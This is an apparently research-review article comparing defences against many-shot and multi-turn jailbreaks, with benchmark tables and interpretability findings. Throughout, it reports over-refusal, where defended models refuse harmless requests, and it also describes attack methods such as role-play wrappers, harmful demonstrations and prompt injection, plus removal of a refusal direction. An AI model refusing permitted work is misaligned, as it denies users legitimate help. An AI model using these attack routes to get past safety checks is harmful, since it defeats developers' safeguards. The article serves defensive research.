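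Activation matching doesn't constrain the answer itself, so the model can still attend to the wrapper while generating it. In a preliminary test, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it processed questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. One possible reason they give for the remaining failures is that the model could still attend to the suggestion while answering.

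For jailbreaks, they trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on HarmBench requests wrapped in several kinds of attack. They kept a pair of clean and wrapped requests only if the model refused the clean one and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table gives attack success rates on two test sets and, on two others, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

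| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Output matching | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
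| Activation matching | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Output matching stopped far more attacks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Irpan and colleagues included no data to discourage over-refusal and expect that adding some would help. The harmless sets contained only 86 and 105 prompts, so the smaller differences are unreliable. Gemini may also have lost some general knowledge. After output matching on jailbreaks, it scored 85.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 90.3% for the original model in the paper's sycophancy experiments.

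Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text might learn to ignore too much. Their over-refusal tests record only whether the model answered, so they would miss a model that answered every harmless request but made less use of its prompt.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

In output matching, the saved answers stay the same throughout training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model write a new answer to the wrapped prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original model, which saw only the clean prompt, then scored each token of that answer:

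gap = log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the probability that the model begins its answer with "Sure" is 0.8 after a role-play prompt, while the frozen copy's probability for that word is 0.001 after the direct request. The difference in log probability is log 800, or about 6.7, and training makes "Sure" less likely.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a role-play version. They tested fixed attacks on new requests, then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and allowed each attacker up to 40 attempts per request. The last three columns show accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

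| Model and training | Fixed attacks | Trained attacker | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Output matching | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| On-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Output matching | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
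| On-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| Output matching | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| On-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The on-policy version resisted the trained attacker almost completely, but it sometimes reduced performance on other tasks. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science and 22 on mathematics. After output matching, gpt-oss-20b had a perfect defence, but this has little value because the model could barely answer anything else.

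Of these benchmarks, IFEval is the most relevant to in-context learning because it requires a model to change how it answers based on the prompt. On-policy training lowered IFEval scores by 8 to 16 points for all three models. The training pairs contained only harmful requests, so they never rewarded a model for using the rest of its prompt.

These gains against jailbreaks don't always appear. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied output matching to five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and the average attack success rate on ClearHarm went from 35% to 36%. A new form of consistency training that matches attention patterns lowered the average to 27%, but raised the rate on Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27%. Filtering left only 65 to 175 harmful requests per model, but this can't fully explain the weaker results, since Han and colleagues used 100.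 The studies also differed in their attacks and training settings. Average scores on mathematics, common sense and factual questions barely changed.

### What the objective would do to demonstrations

None of these three papers tested many-shot jailbreaking. Irpan and colleagues came closest by testing a jailbreak that hides a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones, but the list doesn't show an assistant complying.

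The objective would be simple to apply to many-shot prompts. If the wrapped prompt contains 100 harmful demonstrations and a harmful request, the clean prompt is the request alone, and the target is the model's refusal of the clean prompt. A model that met this target at every prompt length would have a flat harmful curve, the change in slope that Anil and colleagues failed to achieve.

The attacks in the 2024 training were probably too short to change the slope. The filter used by Irpan and colleagues could also fix this, because keeping only the prompts that make the model comply would force a developer to use longer ones.

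Suppose the prompt contains 100 bank messages with their filing codes, followed by a new message. The clean prompt is the new message alone, for which the model can only guess a code. If the demonstrations raise the probability of the right code from 1% to 90%, the on-policy gap for that code is log 90, or 4.5, and training makes the right code less likely. The loss is lowest when the model has learned nothing from the list. The formula is the same for useful and harmful demonstrations, so only the choice of training pairs can separate them.

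Han and colleagues also reversed the pairs by giving the frozen copy a safety fact that the model in training couldn't see. The model in training learned to raise safety concerns without a reminder. Doing this with the bank's list would store the codes in the model's weights, but it wouldn't make the model better at learning another bank's codes from a prompt.

### An experiment that removed harmless learning too

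Gautam and colleagues tested something close to many-shot prompting. They put up to 32 facts about a person into the prompt, each harmless on its own, such as a birthplace or a hobby. With enough of these facts, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model began to answer as that person. It did so for 24 harmful figures, including dictators and fictional villains, and for 20 benign ones, including scientists and artists.

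They then trained the model on 200 pairs. In each pair, the wrapped prompt contained facts about Hitler and a question, and the clean prompt contained only the question. They mixed in 200 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's abilities. The table shows how often the model took on the person's identity after 32 facts.

| What training matched | Harmful figures | Benign figures |
|---|---|---|
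| Untrained model | 93% | 97% |
| Output tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Activations passed between layers | 39% | 49% |
| Attention patterns | 49% | 52% |
| Activations inside the feed-forward layers | 0% | 0% |

Although the training pairs concerned only Hitler, output matching also stopped the model from answering as Einstein or Shakespeare. Training on Gandhi instead gave identical results. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model learned not to adopt any persona from biographical facts. Even forms of this training that were only partly effective reduced the adoption of harmless personas nearly as much as that of harmful ones.

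Gautam and colleagues say that output matching preserves selectivity, because the model's answers to moral questions stayed good after it was given facts about benign figures. But the training would have removed the dangerous behaviour and also a useful one, adopting a character's voice for a novelist. The ordinary instructions didn't prevent this, presumably because none of them required the model to take on a role from its prompt.

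The zeros support only a narrow conclusion, because the test had only four questions, such as "What is your name?", and all four were also in the pool of 19 training questions. The model may have learned fixed answers to those questions while remaining able to adopt a persona elsewhere. The experiment shows that the effect spreads across people, but leaves open whether it also spreads across tasks.

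Another of their experiments suggests that output matching would suit many-shot prompts better than matching internal states. When users reject its answers 20 times in a row, Gemma 3 27B writes as if increasingly distressed. Output matching cut the share of highly distressed replies on the twentieth turn from 62% to zero on everyday requests, whereas the three forms that match internal states raised it to between 85% and 90%. Gautam and colleagues argue that most of a long conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt for those three methods to match. The same is true of a long run of demonstrations, although matching only the final question would avoid part of the problem.

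### A rule for choosing the pairs

One simple rule is to pair each harmful request with its bare version and each harmless prompt with itself. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five models that reason before answering on such pairs. Their training sets contained about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless ones. With activation matching, the success rate of fixed jailbreaks fell to 4% or less on four of the five models, and MMLU scores stayed within a few points of the originals.

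Their harmless prompts were single instructions, so they protected ordinary answers but not learning from demonstrations. Extending the rule to demonstrations would give this loss, where D measures the difference between two answers and λ sets the weight of the harmless pairs:

- **Harmful request:** D(new model given demonstrations and request, original model given request alone)
- **Harmless request:** λ·D(new model given demonstrations and request, original model given the same prompt)

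A model that brought both terms to zero would refuse harmful requests and otherwise answer as before. This policy makes separation possible in principle. Peng and colleagues used a similar term during unlearning to preserve a model's ability to read supplied facts, and it prevented most of the damage to that ability.

A rule that judges only the final request would miss the insult attack, because its questions are innocent. Pairing that prompt with itself would then preserve the abuse. Judging the answer that the demonstrations produce may not distinguish the attack from the novelist's request, since the novelist's foul-tempered character may use the same words. The difference is whether the user asked for those words, so the rule also has to depend on the instructions around the demonstrations.

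Removing the surrounding text can also make a model less safe. If a user describes wanting to poison a relative and then asks for the fatal dose of a painkiller, the bare question looks like an ordinary medical one. Training the model to answer it as if nothing came before would teach it to ignore the warning. With the poison centre's call log, the model might refuse the bare question even though the log gives it good reason to answer. In both cases, consistency training would copy the model's response to the bare question, whether or not that response is right.

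Some requests have no bare version at all. "Mark the next answer the same way" means nothing without the nursing exam that precedes it.

A clean prompt can still include some of the surrounding text. Shah and colleagues also defended models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. Their clean prompt left out only the hidden instructions, keeping the task and the rest of the document. A developer could similarly remove the harmful demonstrations from a mixed prompt and keep those that show a house style, so that the model would refuse in that style.

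Training data could teach these distinctions by changing one part of a prompt at a time:

| Demonstrations | Final request | What the original model sees when it writes the target |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Harmful | Request alone |
| Harmful compliance | Harmless | Request alone |
| Bank messages with codes | New bank message | Whole prompt |
| Bank messages with codes | Harmful | Request alone |
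| One-word answers | Harmless | Whole prompt |
| Insults that nobody asked for | Harmless | Request alone |
| A rude character's dialogue | The next scene | Whole prompt |

The two bank rows share their demonstrations, so a model can't get both right by always relying on them or always ignoring them. The rows on one-word answers and insults both show an assistant departing from its usual manner, and the model has to learn which departures to accept. The prompts in every row would also need similar lengths and formats, so that the model can't simply learn to disregard every long conversation.

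A modified version of Gautam and colleagues' experiment could provide a first test of such mixed pairs. When the prompt contained facts about Hitler, the model would still be trained to answer as it does to the bare question. When it contained facts about Gandhi, the model would be trained to answer as it already does to the whole prompt. If the rule generalised, the model would stop adopting the personas of other harmful figures but still adopt those of benign ones, including on questions absent from training. Each of the original training runs took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

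## Benchmark comparisons of defences and their costs

Consistency training changes a model's weights. A developer can instead add text to each prompt, which also works on models available only through another company's service. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, which Kejia Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, compared the two approaches on the same attacks. Adding one example of a refusal protected the models much better than safety training did, with almost no measured drawbacks.

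### One added refusal against hours of training

Both training methods in the comparison target multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker works up to a harmful request over several turns. *MTSA* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) sets an attacking model against the model to be protected and trains both on the resulting conversations for three rounds. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng et al., 2025) searches for conversations that jailbreak a model, then uses DPO to make the model prefer safe replies, both to the final request and at risky earlier turns.

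SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, needs no training. It adds the same short exchange to the end of every prompt, with a user asking how to get around a system's security checks and the assistant refusing.

Chen and colleagues ran four attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with two sets of harmful requests. Two filled the prompt with harmful demonstrations, and the other two were multi-turn conversations. The table averages attack success over all eight combinations and utility over seven benchmarks. Over-refusal is measured on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

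| Defence | Attack success | Utility | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 33.9 | 9.0% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 68.3% | 33.5 | – |
| Ten refusal examples | 66.5% | 33.2 | – |
| Goal prioritisation (safety before helpfulness) | 63.6% | 32.8 | – |
| MTSA | 33.3% | 31.3 | – |
| MUSE | 30.3% | 32.1 | 28.0% |
| SafeEnd | 2.8% | 33.6 | 9.2% |

For many-shot jailbreaking alone, tested with HarmBench requests, MTSA reduced the attack success rate from 63.5% to 28.0%, MUSE to 25.0% and SafeEnd to 4.2%. Training took 5.5 hours for MTSA and 4.2 hours for MUSE, whereas SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to each answer.

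Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives SafeEnd's average as 2.8%, but the eight entries in its table average 2.3%. In the main table, Qwen2.5 7B complies with 39.5% of requests after 32 demonstrations, but in a later test of longer prompts it complies with 22.0% after 32 and reaches 39.5% only after 256. Llama's 63.5% is likewise listed at 32 demonstrations in one set of results and 64 in the other. The main table may therefore list each model's worst result at any prompt length. SafeEnd's effect is much larger than these discrepancies, but the two sets of results give different estimates of how fast compliance rises with the number of demonstrations.

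The utility baseline may also be unreliable. Three of the scores for undefended Llama 3.1 8B (78.1 on school mathematics, 29.5 on graduate science and 7.1 for conversation) match, after rounding, those Yan and colleagues had published for the older Llama 3 8B. This could be a coincidence, but if Chen and colleagues reused the older scores, part of the measured loss may come from comparing two different models.

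### The cost of training varies between studies

The MTSA and MUSE papers report smaller losses for their own methods. MUSE found Llama 3 8B's mathematics and general knowledge scores unchanged, but its conversation score fell from 7.14 to 6.71. MTSA tested two 7-billion-parameter models and found little change in conversation scores. Its over-refusal results are hard to use because the text reports a rise of 5.62%, while the table shows XSTest refusals falling on both models.

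An independent comparison from October 2026 suggests that the defences' drawbacks depend heavily on the model. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained both methods on the same data and tested them on five sets of multi-turn attacks. XSB is a second set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Model and training | Safe replies under attack | XSTest over-refusal | XSB over-refusal |
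|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 10.8% | 36.5% |
| MUSE | 67.2% | 8.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| MTSA | 84.8% | 38.4% | 53.5% |
| MUSE | 85.7% | 20.4% | 40.9% |

Chen and colleagues found that MUSE tripled over-refusal on Llama 3.1 8B. In this comparison, it slightly lowered over-refusal on XSTest but gave much less protection. On Qwen3-8B, MUSE and MTSA both protected the model well but made it refuse far more harmless requests. A single over-refusal figure for either method therefore means little without knowing the model, the training data and the protection gained.

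Ma and colleagues also tested their own method, in which the model assesses the user's intent and commits to complying or refusing before it writes a reply. The simpler version raised Llama's safe replies to 90.4% but doubled XSTest over-refusal to 20.4%. Half of the training conversations were harmless and were matched to the attacks in length and form. This should stop a model from learning that long conversations are dangerous, but it doesn't teach it that a dangerous-sounding question can be harmless.

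Training on sensitive but harmless conversations may limit over-refusal. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) added 600 of them to a training set of about 4,000 attacks and 2,400 ordinary dialogues. The model weighs a harmless and a hostile reading of the conversation before it answers. Across seven multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, while compliance with harmless requests stayed level (93.0% before, 93.3% after). Safety can therefore improve greatly without more over-refusal, at least for single requests.

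Miah and colleagues also report four benchmarks that put worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.6% on school science questions (25 examples) and from 80.0% to 78.1% on choosing the most likely continuation of a text (10 examples). The other two benchmarks used only three and five examples. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.2% on a set of reasoning tasks and barely changed on professional knowledge, from 43.8% to 43.5%. Of all these comparisons, these four come closest to testing benign in-context learning. But a model can answer school science questions from general knowledge, and without scores for zero examples, the results don't show how much the examples helped.

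### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and their defence by treating demonstrations as a temporary form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning moves a model's weights in the direction that makes each training example more probable. In their account, a demonstration has a similar effect on the model's activations, although the stored weights stay fixed and the effect ends with the prompt. To a first approximation, N harmful demonstrations shift the activations at the final request by:

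ΔZ ≈ −(η/N)·Σ ∇Z·∇Lᵢ

- ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the NLL of the i-th demonstrated answer fastest.
- ∇Z describes how the activations respond to a change in the weights.
- η acts as a learning rate.

The added refusal causes a shift of its own, and the account sums the two:

total shift ≈ shift from the harmful demonstrations + shift from the refusal

As evidence, Chen and colleagues recorded Llama's and Qwen's activations at the end of one harmful request. After one demonstration, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests. They shifted with each doubling of the number of demonstrations, and at 16 they resembled those for harmless requests. The fine-tuning account predicts this gradual shift, but so does the two-mode Bayesian model, in which evidence for the harmful mode builds up with more demonstrations.

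The formula divides the sum by N, so demonstrations that all push in the same direction have the same total effect whether there are 10 or 100 of them. The formula therefore doesn't explain why longer attacks work better. The shift would grow only if η grew with the length of the prompt, and the account gives no reason why it should.

The refusal worked better the later it appeared in the prompt. The many-shot attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without any defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. This is more of a problem for the idea that the examples' updates add up, because a sum is the same in any order and one refusal should therefore work equally well anywhere. Ten refusal examples also did far less than SafeEnd's one, although ten similar updates should outweigh a single update.

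Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so nothing placed after a request can change the activations at the request. SafeEnd therefore can't work the way Chen and colleagues describe, by moving the request's representation back to where it started. It can only affect what comes later, including the answer.

The account could still hold if later text counts for more. Suppose each harmful demonstration reduces the weight of everything before it by 5%, so that 32 demonstrations have a combined weight of about 16 instead of 32. A refusal at the end keeps its full weight, so it would have to count for about 16 times as much as one demonstration to cancel them. A refusal at the start keeps only about a fifth of its weight, so it would have to count for about 83 times as much. A refusal that counts for 40 times as much as one demonstration would therefore work at the end but not at the start.

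Chen and colleagues argue that refusals carry unusual weight because safety training ties a wide range of harmful requests to a narrow set of refusals. But they did not measure the size of either update. A simpler explanation is that the model imitates the refusal that has just appeared in its context. A useful control would be to replace the refusal with an ordinary, harmless exchange. If this also stopped the attack, breaking the run of harmful answers would matter more than the refusal itself.

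### Adding safe examples only when a detector sees risk

Adding safe demonstrations to a prompt can lower performance on harmless tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added eight to every prompt for models that take images as well as text, the average benchmark score fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for the largest Qwen model they tested, from 72.1 to 70.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the smallest. They attribute the losses to an overloaded context.

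Zhang and colleagues built a defence that adds safe demonstrations only when a separate detector detects risk. The detector scores each prompt between 0 and 1. Prompts with low scores go through unchanged, those with high scores get a refusal, and those in between get five safe demonstrations just before the user's request. A developer could delete suspicious demonstrations instead, but Zhang and colleagues leave the user's text alone to preserve in-context learning.

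On Qwen3-VL-8B, the defence cut the success rate of image attacks from 57.65% to 25.61% and of text attacks from 53.08% to 24.39%. Average utility fell slightly, from 72.1 to 71.5. Both parts of the defence contributed, since image attacks succeeded 46.79% of the time with refusals alone and 34.89% with added demonstrations alone.

The detector is the weak point. When Zhang and colleagues designed image attacks to fool it, the attack success rate rose back to 46.80%, and a hardened detector reduced it only to 40.79%. In ordinary tests, the detector missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. Its harmless training examples were everyday questions about pictures, so the 2.4% rate may not hold for other harmless inputs, such as nursing exam questions on drug doses or violent dialogue in a novel.

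### Warnings and reminders

Developers can also add an instruction instead of an example. In 2024, Anil and colleagues cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 61% to 2% in one test by placing warning text around the prompt. The model they tested is now several generations old, so the result may not apply to current models.

Later studies of similar instructions found larger drops in compliance with harmless requests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, reports that an undefended model refused 8.0% of harmless requests, compared with 22.0% with a reminder to behave responsibly, 17.6% with goal prioritisation and 7.2% with added refusal examples. Miah and colleagues adapted the reminder to multi-turn conversations. Their version reduced average attack success from 74.9% to 44.0%, but also reduced compliance with harmless requests from 93.0% to 61.1%.

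An instruction can backfire on some models. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six open models, using harmful requests without a jailbreak. With goal prioritisation, a DeepSeek model accepted 7.5% of these requests instead of 18.1%, but Llama 3.1 8B accepted 25.6% instead of 7.5%. The 2024 warning might therefore work well on current models or hardly at all, and developers would have to test it on each one.

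### Where commercial models stand

Commercial models did fairly well against plain many-shot prompts in the SafeEnd comparison. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-4o complied with 10.2% of HarmBench requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 10.7% with 256 demonstrations. Multi-turn attacks were much more successful, and one succeeded against GPT-4o on every request in the second set. SafeEnd reduced the success rates of the multi-turn attacks to zero on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

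Zhang and colleagues tested two models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table shows how often text attacks succeeded.

| Harmful demonstrations | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% |

These rates are much higher than those for the older models, but this doesn't show that safety has got worse, because Zhang and colleagues also altered the attack inputs, including the final request, to make them more effective. Their 13 forbidden categories include legal, financial and health advice, so many successes would endanger nobody. The steady rise from top to bottom is more informative than the level, because it shows that a dozen harmful demonstrations could still greatly increase compliance in commercial models released well after the 2024 work, at least when an attacker combined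 them with another technique.

Both companies have since released newer models. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on the commercial models they attacked, so their results don't show how much over-refusal accompanies those models' resistance. The system card that a developer publishes with each model would be a natural place to report both resistance and over-refusal for the same version.

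### What these benchmarks leave out

Chen and colleagues used two long-context benchmarks, Loong and LongBench v2, to check that models could still use long prompts with SafeEnd. The answers to Loong's questions are spread across several documents, so it tests whether a model can find and combine facts. A model could do this perfectly and still fail to learn the bank's filing codes from a list of old messages.

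LongBench v2 mixes several kinds of long-context task, and its questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.0, only about two points above that. The drop to 24.5 after MTSA is therefore little evidence of which ability suffered, if any did.

The remaining benchmarks mostly use short prompts, which can make a defence look better than it is. In *LongPIBench* (2026), several prompt-injection defences stopped nearly all attacks on short inputs but failed on long ones, where attack success reached 100% in most cases. SafeEnd held up with as many as 256 harmful demonstrations, but that test measured only its protection against attacks, and the over-refusal tests used single requests.

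SafeEnd could interfere with benign learning in a way that Chen and colleagues' tests would not detect. It leaves the weights intact, so the model can still learn from the prompt, but the added exchange would come between the bank's new message and the model's answer. After hundreds of messages, each followed by a number, the last reply in the prompt would be a refusal in full sentences. The position test suggests that this last reply has an unusually strong influence, so the model might answer in a sentence or even refuse.

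### Benign learning curves before and after a defence

A better benchmark would measure how quickly a model learns a harmless task from its prompt, with and without the defence. The 77-class banking test that Upasani and colleagues used would work well if random numbers replaced the class names. Without demonstrations, a model would be right about 1% of the time, so any higher score would have to come from the prompt. Because the inputs are customers' messages, researchers could also present the same demonstrations both as a list and as a conversation, which the parity task's strings of digits don't allow.

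With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Defence A | 1% | 8% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Defence B | 1% | 20% | 45% | 55% | 55% |

Defence A slows the model's in-context learning, so it needs 64 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that the undefended model reaches with 16. Testing only at 1,024 demonstrations would show a five-point loss and miss most of the damage. With Defence B, the model learns normally at first but stops improving early, which a test with 16 demonstrations would miss.

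Researchers would run the attack on the same models at the same lengths, so that they could compare each defence's harmful curve with its benign one. They would also end some of the banking prompts with a harmful request, to check that the model still refuses after hundreds of harmless demonstrations. They would have to test the whole system as deployed if a defence adds text or uses a detector. If a defence changes the weights, they would also need a control copy of the model with the same amount of ordinary training.

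A second task should require the model to drop a habit, for example by giving one-word answers or copying a company's style. Researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since the two have different causes. They should also pad some short prompts with irrelevant text to the length of the long ones, because very long prompts can lower accuracy even without a defence.

The test would need more data than most of these comparisons used. XSTest has only 250 harmless requests, whereas detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,100 test messages for each model at each prompt length. Fewer are needed if researchers compare the two models' answers message by message.

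## Whether harmful and benign learning use the same internal mechanisms

Learning curves would show how much a defence weakens benign in-context learning, but not whether that loss is avoidable. If a model learns harmful and harmless patterns with the same components, training that slows one kind of learning will probably slow the other. If the components differ, a developer might be able to change only those that learn harmful patterns. The similar power laws on harmful and benign tasks fit both possibilities. Researchers have therefore disabled components, or copied their activity from one prompt to another, to see how the model's answers change.

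### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

Most of this work concerns a model's many attention heads. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 in each of its 32 layers.

Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and make that token more likely to come next. If a letter mentions "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of a task. When a prompt pairs countries with their capitals, the combined outputs of these heads represent something like "name the capital". Researchers can average those outputs and add them to a prompt whose examples don't reveal the task, and the model will often do the task.

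Induction heads could contribute to many-shot jailbreaking by copying the phrase that opens each compliant answer, and function vector heads could contribute by encoding the general task of answering whatever the user asks.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how much each head attended to the token after the earlier match. To find function vector heads, they took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers so that the examples taught nothing. They then restored one head's average output from the unshuffled prompts:

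function vector score = p(right answer with the head's output restored) − p(right answer without it)

Both probabilities are for the shuffled prompt, so a high score means that the head's output alone gives the model a good deal of information about the task.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Disabling the best induction heads would therefore also disable some heads that contribute to function vectors.

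Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by leaving the top 2% of function vector heads untouched when they disabled induction heads, and leaving the top 2% of induction heads untouched when they disabled function vector heads. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output across all tasks, which removes any information about the current task. They disabled between 1% and 20% of heads and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to find the function vector heads.

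In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads in this way lowered accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two effects were about equal.

Earlier researchers had credited induction heads with most in-context learning, partly because they instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads did matter more in all but the smallest models.

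Head counts can also mislead because a model that keeps working without a few labelled induction heads may still depend on the mechanism they belong to. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the five heads that a standard test labels as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's copying. Neighbouring heads that did almost nothing individually supplied nearly all the rest. This is less of a concern for Yin and Steinhardt's results because they disabled up to a fifth of all heads.

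Their results suggest that function vector heads are a good place to start looking for the source of many-shot jailbreaking. But they don't show that harmful learning uses those heads, because the tasks were harmless and the models had no refusal training.

### When examples contradict what a model knows

A model must abandon a habit to comply with a harmful request, but not to name capitals. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a harmless task that also requires abandoning a habit. Their prompts contained sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. Given 3+3, a model could follow arithmetic and answer 6, or follow the examples and answer 7.

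Given 16 examples, Google's Gemma 2 9B followed them 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the same heads' outputs on a prompt containing ordinary sums. The model went back to normal arithmetic every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed very little.

The same six heads also helped with other unusual tasks, including a letter-shifting cipher, addition in base 8, and multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter. Without these heads, the model could still partly do the cipher and the multiple-choice questions, so other components also contribute. In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding heads were in layers 29 to 31, while the function vector heads that earlier researchers found were all before layer 20. So at least in that model, overriding a usual answer involves heads other than those that carry information about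 a simple task.

If models use the same attention heads to depart from their usual answers in many different tasks, they may also use them to stop refusing. But all of these tasks involve shifting an answer by a fixed amount, so they provide limited evidence about harmful requests.

An older experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification examples with consistently wrong labels, as if every sports story were labeled business. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, was 28 points less accurate after 40 such examples than after 40 correct ones. They read off the model's provisional answer at each layer and found that correct and incorrect examples had similar effects up to about the middle of the network, after which the effects diverged sharply.

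They looked for attention heads in late layers that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class, picked the top five using a toy dataset, and disabled them. Averaged over 14 other datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with incorrect examples and prompts with correct ones, and only slightly reduced accuracy with correct examples. Disabling five random heads did little. When only half of the labels were wrong, disabling the top five closed only about 15% of the gap. The effect also may not hold for every model. Disabling all the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy after wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, but did not help the larger GPT-NeoX (45.2% before, 44.4% after).

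Halawi and colleagues conclude that models often process benign and harmful behaviour differently, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. GPT-J could already recognise sports stories, so it had little to learn from correct labels, and its accuracy with them doesn't show that benign in-context learning survived. The wrong labels also followed a consistent rule that a user might have intended. For example, a bank might file lost cards under a code that most people would read as "refund". It would want the model to follow that rule, which is the behaviour Halawi and colleagues tried to prevent.

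On this view, the five heads help a model use what is in the prompt in place of what it learned in training, whether or not doing so is harmful. Ye and colleagues similarly warn that disabling such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

### Separate machinery for recognising harm and refusing

There is better evidence that models have internal mechanisms dedicated to safety. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models by taking the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

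Models appear to recognise harm in a separate step from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a second direction that represents how harmful a request is. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they reversed the usual link between judgement and reply by asking models to say yes if a request was harmful and no if it was harmless. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models judge harmless requests to be harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. According to an online summary of the paper, a model may judge a request harmless and still refuse it. Some over-refusal may therefore come from the refusal step, and better recognition of harm wouldn't fix it.

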